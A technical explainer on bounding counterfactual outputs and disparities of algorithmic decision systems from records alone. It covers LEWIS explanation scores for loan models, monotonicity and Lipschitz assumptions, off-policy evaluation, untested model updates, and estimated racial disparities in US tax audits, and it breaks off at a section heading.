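Lower bound = the larger of 0 and {P[y(x) = 1] − P[x, y = 1] − P[x′, y = 1] − P[all other values]} / P[x′, y = 0]

Upper bound = the smaller of 1 and {P[y(x) = 1] − P[x, y = 1]} / P[x′, y = 0]

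The records don't contain P[y(x) = 1], so LEWIS also needs a causal diagram. If the diagram shows that certain recorded factors c account for all the confounding, LEWIS compares people who are alike on those factors and averages the results. Under monotonicity the score is then exact:

Sufficiency = {Σ P[y = 1 | c, x] × P[c | x′] − P[y = 1 | x′]} / P[y = 0 | x′]

Suppose the auditor's file did have a debt column, and the diagram had arrows from debt to income and to the decision. In band A, the model approved everyone with low debt and nobody else, and 40% of band B applicants have low debt. The sum is 0.40, so sufficiency is (0.40 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0, which is correct for a model that ignores income. Without the debt column, the same formula gives (0.70 − 0.40)/0.60, or 50%.

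Galhotra and colleagues use repayment duration to show why a diagram alone isn't enough. In their diagram, gender and age account for all the confounding between duration and approval, so the records determine what share of all applicants the lender would approve if everyone chose 24 months, but not what share of the rejected applicants it would approve. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants got a loan, and that 200 chose 24 months, of whom 120 got one. If adjusting for gender and age gives 600 approvals with everyone at 24 months, between 100 and 420 of the 500 rejected applicants would have been approved, or 20% to 84%. Monotonicity in duration doesn't determine this share either, because a move to 24 months lengthens some loans and shortens others.

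### When LEWIS can work from records alone

Galhotra and colleagues say LEWIS needs only a model's input-output data, and it can compute the scores without submitting new inputs. But a fixed file limits it in two ways. When an attribute's values have no natural order, such as loan purposes, LEWIS infers one by comparing the model's outputs. An auditor without query access can compare only the outputs on file, and confounding may put the values in the wrong order. Also, an explanation for one person uses all of that person's recorded attributes, so the file may contain no comparable record. LEWIS fills such gaps with a regression, whose predictions nobody can check without running the model.

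Records are enough without a diagram if the model is deterministic, the file contains all its inputs, and an applicant in band A matches the rejected one on everything except income. The matching applicant's output is then what the model would have given the rejected applicant if only the income input had been changed to band A.

If the user has no causal knowledge, LEWIS assumes both monotonicity and no confounding. For the loan file, it would report 50%, although the range without either assumption is 0 to 100%. Galhotra and colleagues defend this by arguing that other explanation methods also make causal assumptions, often implicitly. The comparison is fair, but the users who know least still get an answer based on the strongest assumptions. Reporting the full range by default would be safer.

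### Tests of LEWIS

The tests used four real datasets: 1,000 German credit records, 48,000 records on income, 5,200 on Broward County defendants and 1,886 on drug use. Galhotra and colleagues mostly explained models they had trained themselves. For German credit, credit history and the status of the applicant's current account had sufficiency scores near 100% but low necessity scores, so improving either would usually turn a rejection into an approval, but worsening one would seldom undo an approval. The true scores are unknown for these datasets, so the researchers could only check that the results agreed with intuition and earlier studies.

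In one analysis of recorded COMPAS scores, additional prior or juvenile offences were more likely to raise a Black defendant's score than a white defendant's. The researchers took this as confirmation that COMPAS was biased, but the data had only seven attributes, so the difference could come from questionnaire answers missing from the data.

The researchers could check the scores only on 10,000 synthetic credit records, because they had written the equations behind them. The average scores were close to the true ones, and the estimates varied less as the sample grew. LEWIS also recommended changes for 1,000 rejected applicants to make, aiming for at least a 90% chance of approval, and every recommendation met that target with the least possible effort.

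They then broke monotonicity by changing how age affected the outcome. The estimates stayed within 5% of the truth as long as fewer than a quarter of the people with a good outcome would have lost it by moving to the supposedly better value. That tolerance depends on the data. Suppose there is no confounding in the loan file and a quarter of the 240 people approved in band B would lose their loan in band A. For N to remain 700, another 60 rejected applicants must gain a loan. The true sufficiency is then 240/360, or 67%, while the formula still gives 50%.

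The error always goes in this direction, because Tian and Pearl prove that the exact value under monotonicity is still a lower bound without it. So if the diagram is right, Maeve's 28% is a lower bound, which is safer for someone deciding whether a change is worth making.

### How far lenders' models are monotone

Monotonicity is easier to defend for credit models than for most others, because lenders often build it in. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) says that validation teams would reject a scorecard in which using more of one's credit limit lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. Common software for boosted trees can enforce monotonicity on individual features.

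Monotonicity constraints also reduce accuracy only slightly. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained models with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries. The constraints reduced AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, by at most 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on the two largest datasets. Lenders therefore have little reason to avoid the constraints, but a particular lender may not have used them. In models without the constraints, Koklev found local reversals, where a longer payment delay slightly lowered the predicted risk.

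Even a constrained model is usually monotone in only some features. Koklev constrained from 20% of the features (4 of 20, for German credit) to 64%, depending on the dataset. He considers the direction of income's effect clear enough to constrain, but recommends leaving age free unless the data support a direction, because its effect is often U-shaped. Categories such as loan purpose have no order to enforce. Sources can also disagree about a feature's direction. Koklev treats a larger loan as riskier, but in the LEWIS results, asking for a larger loan would improve Maeve's chances.

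*Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives the usual definition of monotonicity, in which raising one feature while holding all others fixed never lowers the output. Interactions between features can't break this constraint, because it applies at every combination of the other features. But it covers only changes to the input. The paper also describes a second kind, pairwise monotonicity, which requires a payment more than three months late to count for more than one less than three months late. This would help with a different counterfactual, in which an applicant had paid a long-overdue bill sooner but still late.

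The guarantee can also fail when features are computed from raw data. Tan points out that lenders usually enforce monotonicity on the scorecard's features, but many of those features, such as changes in a balance, are not monotone in the underlying amounts. Suppose a score penalises a rise in card debt over six months, and an applicant owed $1,000 in January and $2,000 in June. If the applicant had owed $500 in January instead, the rise would have been $1,500 and the score would have been worse, despite the lower debt. Tan proposes requiring monotonicity in every raw input, but this is stricter than current practice.

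Finally, a monotone score guarantees monotone decisions if there is a single fixed cut-off, but a lender might send band A applicants to a different product with a higher cut-off. Or it might fund only its 520 best applicants. A higher income could then still win one person a loan, but moving everyone to band A would still produce only 520 approvals, so N would be a poor guide to that person's chances.

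### Unrecorded inputs and human overrides

The assumption of no confounding is much harder to defend than monotonicity. Lenders use credit bureau data that an auditor's file may lack, and people with higher incomes tend to have better credit histories. If better histories make approval more likely, the approval rate in band A overstates the rate at which band B applicants would have been approved in band A, and 50% is too high.

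Staff decisions are another unrecorded factor. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks the credit of a random 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Loan officers also override some results, approving 5% of men who fail the check and rejecting 10% of women who pass. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejected her. She would have had an 18% chance of a loan with good credit (20% × 90%), and a 4.5% chance if she were a man with bad credit (90% × 5%).

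Urbaniak and colleagues object that these figures rank credit above gender, although the bank never looked at Alice's credit. Their alternative score holds fixed which steps took place, but it requires a complete causal model, which an outside auditor rarely has. For the narrower question of whether Alice would have got the loan, a log of whether the bank checked her matters more than the choice of score. If nobody knows whether it did, 18% is correct. If a log shows that it didn't, the chance falls to 0, because good credit wouldn't have prompted a check.

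The example also shows why approval rates can't establish monotonicity. The bank approves men with good credit far more often than women with good credit. But if it selects whom to check independently for each sex, it would not have checked a tenth of the women it approved if they had been men, and it would have rejected them.

### Which violations records can reveal

| Problem | What the file can show | What else would help |
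|---|---|---|
| Higher income sometimes hurts | Two applicants alike on every input, with only the lower earner approved; this is proof only if the file has all the inputs and the model is fixed and deterministic | The constraints the lender used in training |
| Unrecorded inputs | Different outputs for identical records, although randomness or overrides could also cause this | A full list of inputs, and their values |
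| Human overrides | Disagreement between the model's recommendation and the final decision, if the file has both | The log of overrides |
| A new model or cut-off | A sudden change in approval rates, although the mix of applicants may also have changed | Version history |

Failing to find these signs proves little, since the file may lack the pair of applicants that would expose the problem. If band A had the lower approval rate, monotonicity and no confounding could not both hold, but the file would not show which had failed.

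A trustworthy figure for N allows a stronger test. Monotonicity requires N to be at least 520, the number of applicants the model approved. If the owner reports 450, at least 70 of the 240 people approved in band B would have lost their loan in band A. Any figure other than 700 would refute the assumption of no confounding. A figure from 520 to 879 is consistent with monotonicity but can't confirm it, because gains and losses may partly cancel. For example, N would be 700 if 180 of the 360 rejected applicants in band B gained approval in band A and nobody lost it, but also if all 360 gained approval and 180 others lost it.

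## Bounding outputs for inputs and models missing from the records

The loan file had hundreds of applicants in each income band, so an auditor could compare a rejected applicant with people who earned more. But an applicant may ask about an income that no one in the file had, or a hospital may ask how patients would fare under a model version it has never used. The auditor then needs an assumption that connects the missing case to the recorded ones. A common one is smoothness, which means that similar inputs get similar outputs.

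### Bounds from a limit on steepness

Suppose a model is deterministic and the file contains all its inputs. An applicant with an income of $30,000 scored 50. Another applicant, identical on every other input, had an income of $50,000 and scored 62. The first applicant asks what she would have scored with an income of $38,000.

A Lipschitz constant, L, is the most the output can change per unit of input. If f is the model and d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, then:

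|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

If L is 1, her score at 38 can differ from 50 by at most 8 points, so it lies between 42 and 58. It can differ from the other applicant's 62 by at most 12, so it also lies between 50 and 74. Both must hold, which leaves 50 to 58. With any number of records, the rule is:

Lower bound = the largest value of (recorded output − L × distance)

Upper bound = the smallest value of (recorded output + L × distance)

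| L | Allowed by the record at 30 | Allowed by the record at 50 | Score at 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45.2 to 54.8 | 54.8 to 69.2 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 42 to 58 | 50 to 74 | 50 to 58 |
| 2 | 34 to 66 | 38 to 86 | 38 to 66 |

Regier and Stark (2013), in *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, use the same two formulas to study emulators, which are fast approximations of slow computer models. The bounds are sharp, because each bound is itself a possible model that matches all the records and is never steeper than L. Regier and Stark also prove that the midpoint between the bounds is the guess with the smallest worst-case error. When L is 1, the midpoint is 54, which is wrong by at most 4 points.

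The range widens with distance from the records. At an income of 70, with L still at 1, the score could be anything from 42 to 82. If L has no limit, only the no-assumption bounds remain.

### Why the records cannot show that L is small enough

The two scores differ by 12 points over 20 units of income, so L must be at least 0.6. Setting L to exactly 0.6 gives a single answer, 54.8, but only because it forces the score to rise in a straight line. The true score might stay at 50 until an income of 45 and then climb steeply. More records can raise this minimum but can't set a maximum, because the model could be steeper somewhere between them. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) likewise states that nobody can estimate an upper limit for L without sampling every input, because L is a maximum over all inputs.

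Analysts often use the smallest L that fits the data anyway. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) proves that this estimate approaches the best value as data accumulate, under conditions on how the data arrive. In a fixed file, it can be far too low. Regier and Stark tested it on a standard eight-input formula for water flow through a borehole, and worked out from the formula that the true L was between 944 and 1,200. A sample of 1,000 points gave an estimate of 367, and a second sample, with points placed very close together to catch steep slopes, gave 576.

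One remedy is to multiply the estimate by a safety factor, as *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, does in its simulations. The records can't show which factor is large enough, but documentation sometimes can. If a scorecard adds 0.8 points per thousand dollars of income and uses income nowhere else, L is 0.8 for a change in income alone.

Without such a document, the auditor can ask how large L could be before the conclusion fails. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) recommend this over committing to one value of L in advance. If the pass mark is 45, the applicant would pass at an income of 38 as long as L is no more than about 1.4, more than twice the slope between the two records. People can then debate whether the model could be that steep.

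### Trees, cut-offs and hard rules

Some models, such as decision trees, have no finite L because their output stays constant over a stretch of inputs and then jumps. A tree that scores 50 for incomes below 37 and 62 for incomes of 37 or more matches both records, but its score of 62 at an income of 38 is outside the range of 50 to 58. Boosted trees make many small jumps, so their output may look smooth over a wide range of incomes and still change abruptly at a particular income.

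An auditor could allow for jumps by letting outputs differ by up to L times the distance between inputs, plus a fixed amount. If L is 1 and jumps can add at most 12 points, the score at an income of 38 lies between 38 and 70. Monotonicity, which many lenders build into their models, is more useful here because it holds however abruptly the score rises, and it narrows the range to between 50 and 62. But it gives no upper limit for incomes above the highest one recorded, where smoothness still would.

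Cut-offs cause the same problem when the file contains only decisions. Approval jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark, even if the score behind it changes gradually. An auditor who has the scores should bound the score first and apply the cut-off afterwards. If the bounds on the score are 50 and 58, a pass mark of 60 means rejection and a pass mark of 55 leaves the decision open.

Hard rules are more dangerous because the records may contain no trace of them. Suppose the lender gives a score of 0 to anyone with an income below 20. With L at 1, the bounds from the two records would put the score at an income of 18 between 38 and 62, although the actual score is 0. No amount of data on incomes above 20 would expose the error. An auditor who learns of the rule can bound each case using only records from the same side of the cutoff.

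### Choosing a distance

The example kept all other inputs equal. When no record matches on everything else, the auditor has to decide how different two applicants are. Suppose a third applicant had an income of 38 and scored 44, but had one late payment, while the other two had none. If a late payment counts as much as 10 units of income, this record allows scores from 34 to 54 and narrows the answer from 50–58 to 50–54. If it counts as much as 20 units, the record allows scores from 24 to 64 and does not narrow the answer. The weight is therefore another assumption about the model, because it limits how much a late payment could change the score.

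Categories such as loan purpose have no natural distance between them, and distance is even harder to define for prompts to a language model. Khan and colleagues warn that if the analyst measures distance by counting mismatched categories, smoothness may hold only with a large L, because average outcomes can differ greatly between categories.

When a model has many input variables, every record also tends to be far from the case in question. Regier and Stark examined 1,154 runs of a climate model with 21 input variables, where each run had taken several days on a supercomputer. Even with the smallest L that fitted the runs, the worst-case error they guaranteed was no smaller than that from a single run at the centre of the input space. But having many input variables doesn't always make the error this hard to reduce. For a simple cone-shaped function, also with 21 input variables, 43 well-placed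 points halved the worst-case error.

### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

Khan and colleagues use smoothness for off-policy evaluation, which means using logs from one policy to work out the average result under another. Here a policy is a rule that chooses, possibly at random, which article a website shows each visitor, and the result is how often visitors click.

The usual solution is to reweight the logs. If the old policy showed an article to 10% of a certain kind of visitor and the new one would show it to 30%, each recorded showing counts three times. If the old policy never showed the article to such visitors, there is nothing to reweight, and we can't use the logs to confirm an extrapolation from other visitors. This lack of overlap still limits new methods. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026), for example, excludes logs in which the old policy had no chance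 of taking an action that the new one might take.

Khan and colleagues split the new policy's average outcome into two parts. They estimate the part with overlap by reweighting and bound the rest with two linear programs. One program sets the expected outcomes of visitors without overlap to make the average as low as possible, and the other sets them to make it as high as possible. Visitors with overlap keep the expected outcomes given by a curve fitted to the logs, and no two visitors' expected outcomes may differ by more than L times the distance between them.

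The programs have a simple solution. For each visitor without overlap, the lowest possible value is the largest value of (fitted outcome − L × distance) among visitors with overlap, the same rule as for the loan applicant. Visitors without overlap can't narrow one another's ranges, because going from a visitor with overlap through one without covers at least as much distance as going directly, so the resulting limit is no tighter. In the worst case, solving the programs directly takes time proportional to the fifth power of the number of records, while the formula needs only the square. The formula fails if the analyst assumes monotonicity as well as smoothness.

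The first test used a yeast dataset with 1,299 records, eight features and four classes. A policy guessed the class and earned 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The new policy drew its guesses from the probabilities of a logistic regression, and the old policy did the same but never guessed a class with a probability below 5%. The table gives the share of simulated samples in which the range, widened by one percentage point at each end, contained the true average. The figures in brackets give the share in which the fitted curve was no steeper than L. The method gives no range when the curve is steeper than that.

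| L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% (79%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| 2 | 60% (100%) | 86% (99.5%) | 10% (11%) |
| 3 | 65% (100%) | 90% (100%) | 97% (100%) |
| 5 | 71% (100%) | 93% (100%) | 98% (100%) |
| No limit | 75% (100%) | 96% (100%) | 99% (100%) |

An L of 2 passed the check with 5,000 records but failed with 10,000, so an analyst with only 5,000 would have had little reason to doubt it. The check also depends on how the curve is fitted. Khan and colleagues recommend smooth methods because curves fitted with trees may pass only at large values of L. In a separate comparison on simplified yeast data, the ranges from Ben-Michael and colleagues' method were 43% to 58% wider. That method is designed to choose a safe policy, and loose bounds do less harm for that purpose.

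The second test used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site picked featured articles at random. Khan and colleagues simulated a more selective policy. Visitors who scored above 0.5 on one feature could see any article, and the rest saw only articles from a more promising half. They then asked what the click rate would be with a lower threshold, which would let some visitors see articles that such visitors never saw in the simulated logs.

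| New threshold | Visits without overlap | How much narrower the range is than the no-assumption range, with L at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

Because the original data were random, the researchers could check the answers. The fitted curve alone overestimated the click rate, most where it extrapolated furthest, and the ranges also widened there. The researchers also showed how a website might use the result. With a threshold of 0.30, the click rate would be at least 4.5% as long as L was no more than 0.5.

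Both tests have artificial gaps, but in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version of the method to real conference records. An algorithm had assigned reviewers to papers partly at random. At a workshop with 95 papers, fewer than 10% of recorded pairs violated an L of 30, fewer than 5% violated an L of 50, and fewer than 1% violated an L of 300. Some violations are expected because reviewers' ratings of their own expertise are noisy. For a deterministic model with all its inputs recorded, a single violation would refute L. Even an L of 300 was informative, because the typical missing pairing was only 0.0014 away from a recorded one, which limits the difference in expertise to about 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's own work raised average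 expertise, up to the point where too few of the new pairings resembled recorded ones.

### Why an average is easier to bound than one output

These results don't carry over directly to a rejected applicant, because no part of a single output missing from the records is known, whereas in the Yahoo test at least 83% of visits had overlap, so most of the average was known before anyone assumed smoothness.

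An average can also be smooth when individual outputs are not. Suppose a lender requires a credit rating above a cut-off, and the auditor's file lacks the ratings. The approval rate may rise gently with income because people with higher incomes tend to have better ratings, even though each applicant is clearly above or below the cut-off. A narrow range for the approval rate at an income of 38 is then little help in predicting the lender's decision on one applicant.

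Bounding averages over noisy outcomes also takes more records, because the analyst must first estimate the curve. Khan and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases, the error in the bounds shrinks slowly as records are added, whatever the method. With eight features, halving the typical error could take about 1,000 times as many records. This problem does not arise for a deterministic model, because each recorded output is exact.

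Finally, Khan and colleagues assume that the analyst knows how often each policy would take each action, but not how people would respond. An auditor without query access often doesn't even know what the new policy would do.

Analysts can sometimes avoid the gap by changing the question. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that replace the new policy with one that takes only actions found in the logs, though this may not be the policy analysts wanted to evaluate. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) estimates the difference in value between two policies instead of the value of each. If both policies would take each unrecorded action equally often, the contributions of those actions cancel, and the records determine the difference exactly.

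### An updated model that no trial has tested

Hospitals and courts sometimes test a model in a randomised trial, where chance decides which staff or cases get its advice. Developers then update the model, and repeating the trial each time would be too slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) examines what the old trial implies about the new version. If the old model alerted doctors to patients with a risk score above some threshold, and the update lowers that threshold, the trial has no outcomes with an alert for patients whose scores fall between the two thresholds. Doctors may also respond differently to the same alert if they trust the new model more or less than the old one.

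Chen and Oberst assume that, for a given output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. This doesn't help with patients who never had an alert, whose outcomes could still be anything. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow the range by using the correct answer for each case, such as the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached. They make two monotonicity assumptions:

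1. For the same person, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
2. If a model performs better for people of a certain kind, its correct predictions for them lead to outcomes at least as good, and its incorrect ones to outcomes no better, because users trust it more.

The second assumption replaces Chen and Oberst's version, which doesn't account for the harm a trusted model can do when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues add an optional assumption that doctors who get no alert act as they would without a model.

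Suppose 80% of a group of patients survived without alerts, and the new model would send an alert for all of them. If the alerts are correct, survival would be between 80% and 100%. If they are wrong, it would be between 0% and 80%. If half the alerts are correct, and survival without alerts was the same in both halves, survival would be between 40% and 90%. Without the first assumption, the range would be 0% to 100%.

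Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated bail decisions, based on data from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6. The outcome was a number between 0 and 1 that was higher if the defendant appeared in court and slightly lower if bail was required.

| Evidence and new model | True value | Range | Width | Width with Chen and Oberst's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with alerts above 3; new model alerts above 1 | 0.726 | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
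| Same trial; new model uses a new risk score | 0.728 | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| No trial, only earlier records; alerts above 3 | 0.696 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| No trial, only earlier records; alerts above 1 | 0.695 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.802 |
| As in the third row, with some correct answers missing | 0.697 | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.204 | 0.281 |

Every range contained the true value, and the first four were at most about half as wide as before. Most of the improvement came from the first assumption. The ranges were widest when the new model sent far more alerts than the old one, as in the first row, where the share of defendants with an alert rose from 28% to 80%. But the simulated judges responded more strongly to alerts from more precise models, much as the second assumption requires. The test therefore can't show whether real judges respond this way.

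A trial of at least two models can refute the assumptions. For cases where one model was right and the other wrong, the researcher compares the average outcomes under each model. If people did worse with the correct model, the first assumption is false. This could happen if doctors tended to do the opposite of what the model advised. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because the assumption concerns each individual and the test compares averages. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in the original trial, both to allow this test and to make it more likely that a later version's outputs will already have appeared in the trial.

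The method also needs the correct answer for everyone, and the model's prediction must not affect that answer. This suits diagnosis better than bail, since nobody can observe whether a defendant held on bail would have failed to appear if released without it. The last row of the table shows the result of one simulation with those answers hidden. The range still contained the true value, but the method doesn't guarantee this when answers are missing.

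An auditor would also need the new model's predictions for everyone in the old trial. The model's owner could supply these without giving access to it, but the auditor would have to trust that they came from the version the owner plans to deploy.

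## Bounding racial disparity in US tax audits when race is not recorded

In the previous cases, the auditor lacked some of the outputs. Here, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) knows which US tax returns it audited, but it doesn't record taxpayers' race, so it can't directly compare how often it audits Black taxpayers and everyone else.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts bounds on the racial disparity in audit rates. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025. According to Stanford's AI research institute (Stanford HAI, 2023), the work became possible when President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists then gave the researchers anonymised data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The researchers also used nearly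 72,000 audits of taxpayers the IRS picked at random between 2010 and 2014 to learn how accurately people report their taxes.

The IRS showed members of the team its confidential process for choosing which returns to audit, but its policy prevented them from publishing anything that could help people avoid an audit, such as which details on a return make an audit likely. Outsiders therefore cannot check part of the analysis.

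Much of the study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends on their income and number of children. It is refundable, so workers can receive it even if they owe no tax. About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns came from the Dependent Database, a programme that flags returns using rules and risk scores, without human review of the selection. Race is not an input, so changing race alone would not affect which returns are flagged. But an automated process can still select one racial group far more often than another.

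### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 30% of people in a neighbourhood are Black, so the odds that a resident is Black are 3 to 7. If a taxpayer's surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, the odds become 9 to 7. If the first name is also twice as common among Black people, the odds become 18 to 7, a probability of 72%. This calculation assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which the researchers concede is probably false.

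A US regulator used an earlier version of the method, which did not use first names, in a case that led Ally Bank to pay $98 million over car loans to minority borrowers (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black, because labelling everyone above 50% as Black and then counting audits would have misclassified many people. In records where the researchers knew people's race, that rule missed 32% of Black taxpayers, and 35% of the people it labelled Black were not.

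### Why the records alone leave the direction open

Kallus and colleagues worked out what such data can establish without further assumptions. Take two neighbourhoods where the auditor knows the racial mix and the number of audits, but not the race of the people audited:

| Neighbourhood | Taxpayers | Black taxpayers | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 800 | 20 |
| South | 1,000 | 200 | 8 |

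Each neighbourhood has more Black taxpayers than audits, so all 28 audits could have gone to Black taxpayers. The audit rate would then be 2.8% for the 1,000 Black taxpayers and zero for the others. All 28 could also have gone to the 1,000 non-Black taxpayers. The gap between the two rates therefore lies anywhere from −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points.

The general rule is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how often two things can occur together when only their separate frequencies are known. Within any group of people with the same recorded details:

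Lowest share both Black and audited = the larger of 0 and (share Black + share audited − 1)

Highest share both Black and audited = the smaller of the share Black and the share audited

Kallus and colleagues apply these limits to every group and add up the results. The bounds are as narrow as the data allow, and they shrink to a single answer only if the recorded details perfectly predict either race or the decision for each person. In their tests, genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow bounds for a study of drug doses, but location and income gave wide bounds for mortgage decisions.

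This method works poorly for tax audits because they are so rare. The IRS audited about one return in 190, so in almost any group, either the Black taxpayers or the non-Black taxpayers could account for all the audits. Elzayn and colleagues publish the audit rates for 20 groups of taxpayers, sorted by their probability of being Black. Applying the inequality to those figures gives a gap of −0.54 to +4.31 percentage points. Only in the last group must some of the audited taxpayers have been Black, because 1.99% of its members were audited and only 1.80% were not Black. Elzayn and colleagues report that the bounds could not establish even the direction of the disparity.

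### Two estimates that can enclose the true gap

To narrow the range, Elzayn and colleagues calculated the gap in two ways. The first, the probabilistic estimate, counts each person partly in both groups. Someone with a 72% probability of being Black counts as 0.72 of a Black taxpayer and 0.28 of a non-Black one. Write b for this probability and Y for the audit decision, with 1 for an audit and 0 for none:

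Probabilistic estimate = Σ bY / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b)

In the example, b is 0.8 for everyone in North and 0.2 for everyone in South. The audit rate for Black taxpayers is (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8)/1,000, or 1.76%. For non-Black taxpayers it is 1.04%, so the gap is 0.72 percentage points. This gap is correct if Black and non-Black taxpayers in the same neighbourhood have the same audit rate.

The second, the linear estimate, is the slope of a straight line relating audits to b. Moving from South to North raises b by 0.6 and the audit rate by 1.2 points, so the slope is 2.0 points. Extending the line gives an audit rate of 0.4% where nobody is Black and 2.4% where everybody is. This estimate is correct if Black taxpayers have the same audit rate in both neighbourhoods, and so do other taxpayers.

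Neither assumption is very believable, but the ways in which they fail can be informative. Suppose the 28 audits really went to these people:

| Neighbourhood | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| North | 18 of 800 (2.25%) | 2 of 200 (1.00%) |
| South | 3 of 200 (1.50%) | 5 of 800 (0.63%) |
| Both | 21 of 1,000 (2.10%) | 7 of 1,000 (0.70%) |

The true gap, 1.40 points, lies between the two estimates. The probabilistic estimate is too low because it leaves out the racial gap within each neighbourhood. The linear estimate is too high because it attributes the whole difference between neighbourhoods to race, although people of either race are audited more often in North.

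Elzayn and colleagues prove the general relationship. Let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, and D be the true gap. As the sample grows, the estimates approach:

Probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

Linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Var is variance. The first covariance compares Black and non-Black taxpayers with the same b. The second compares people of the same race with different values of b. If both average covariances are zero or positive, the true gap is at least the probabilistic estimate and at most the linear one. If both are negative, the linear estimate is the lower bound and the probabilistic estimate is the upper bound. If they have opposite signs, both estimates are too high or both are too low, so the true gap is not between them.

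There are reasons to expect both covariances to be positive here. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and the rules on who may claim a child probably expose unmarried parents to more audits, even among people with similar names and addresses. Some studies also find that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income groups more often. Assuming that both covariances are positive is much weaker than assuming that either is exactly zero. As a check, the researchers used a computer to search for the smallest and largest gaps compatible with the 20 groups and both sign conditions, and the results almost exactly matched the two estimates.

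### Checking the conditions against voter records

Unlike most of the assumptions in the earlier cases, these conditions can be checked wherever race is recorded. North Carolina's public voter register lists race for most voters. Treasury staff used names and addresses to match the register to the tax records of about 2.5 million people, 47% of the state's taxpayers.

Both covariances were clearly positive for all matched taxpayers and for those who claimed the EITC. The true gap in the matched records was 0.84 points. After the researchers used the same records to correct the race probabilities, the two estimates for this sample were about 0.5 and 1.1 points. Among people who didn't claim the EITC, the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero, so the linear estimate may not be an upper bound for them.

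The researchers must assume that the result of the check also holds in the rest of the country, where they don't know taxpayers' race. They reweighted the North Carolina records to resemble the national population and got the same signs. They also got similar results with voter records from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee. However, all seven states are in the South, and names and neighbourhoods may be related to audits differently elsewhere. The check also leaves out people who don't register to vote or who have moved since registering.

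### How large the gap is

| Taxpayers | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, probabilistic estimate | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| All, linear estimate | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 | 4.7 |
| EITC claimants, probabilistic estimate | 2.99% | 1.04% | 1.95 | 2.9 |
| EITC claimants, linear estimate | 3.73% | 0.85% | 2.89 | 4.4 |

The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. With 148 million returns, sampling error is tiny, and the choice of method for estimating race matters more. Estimating race from neighbourhood alone gives a range of 0.70 to 1.74 points, and correcting the probabilities with the North Carolina data gives 0.77 to 1.62. An auditor who is unsure which method is best could report 0.70 to 1.74, which is about twice as wide as the published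 range but still well above zero.

News coverage sometimes reported one end of the range as if it were the answer. Fortune (2024) wrote that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of the audits of those claims. The 43% figure matches the probabilistic estimate. The linear estimate implies that they faced more than half.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants of any race more often than other people. By the researchers' preferred calculation, this accounts for only 20% to 21% of the overall gap, while racial differences in audit rates among EITC claimants account for 70% to 73%. A report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites a figure of 78% for EITC audits. The study's alternative calculations put the share due to differences among claimants between 32% and 83%, depending on which group's rate of claiming the credit is the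 baseline. The gap was largest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than 4 percentage points.

### Simulating other ways to choose audits

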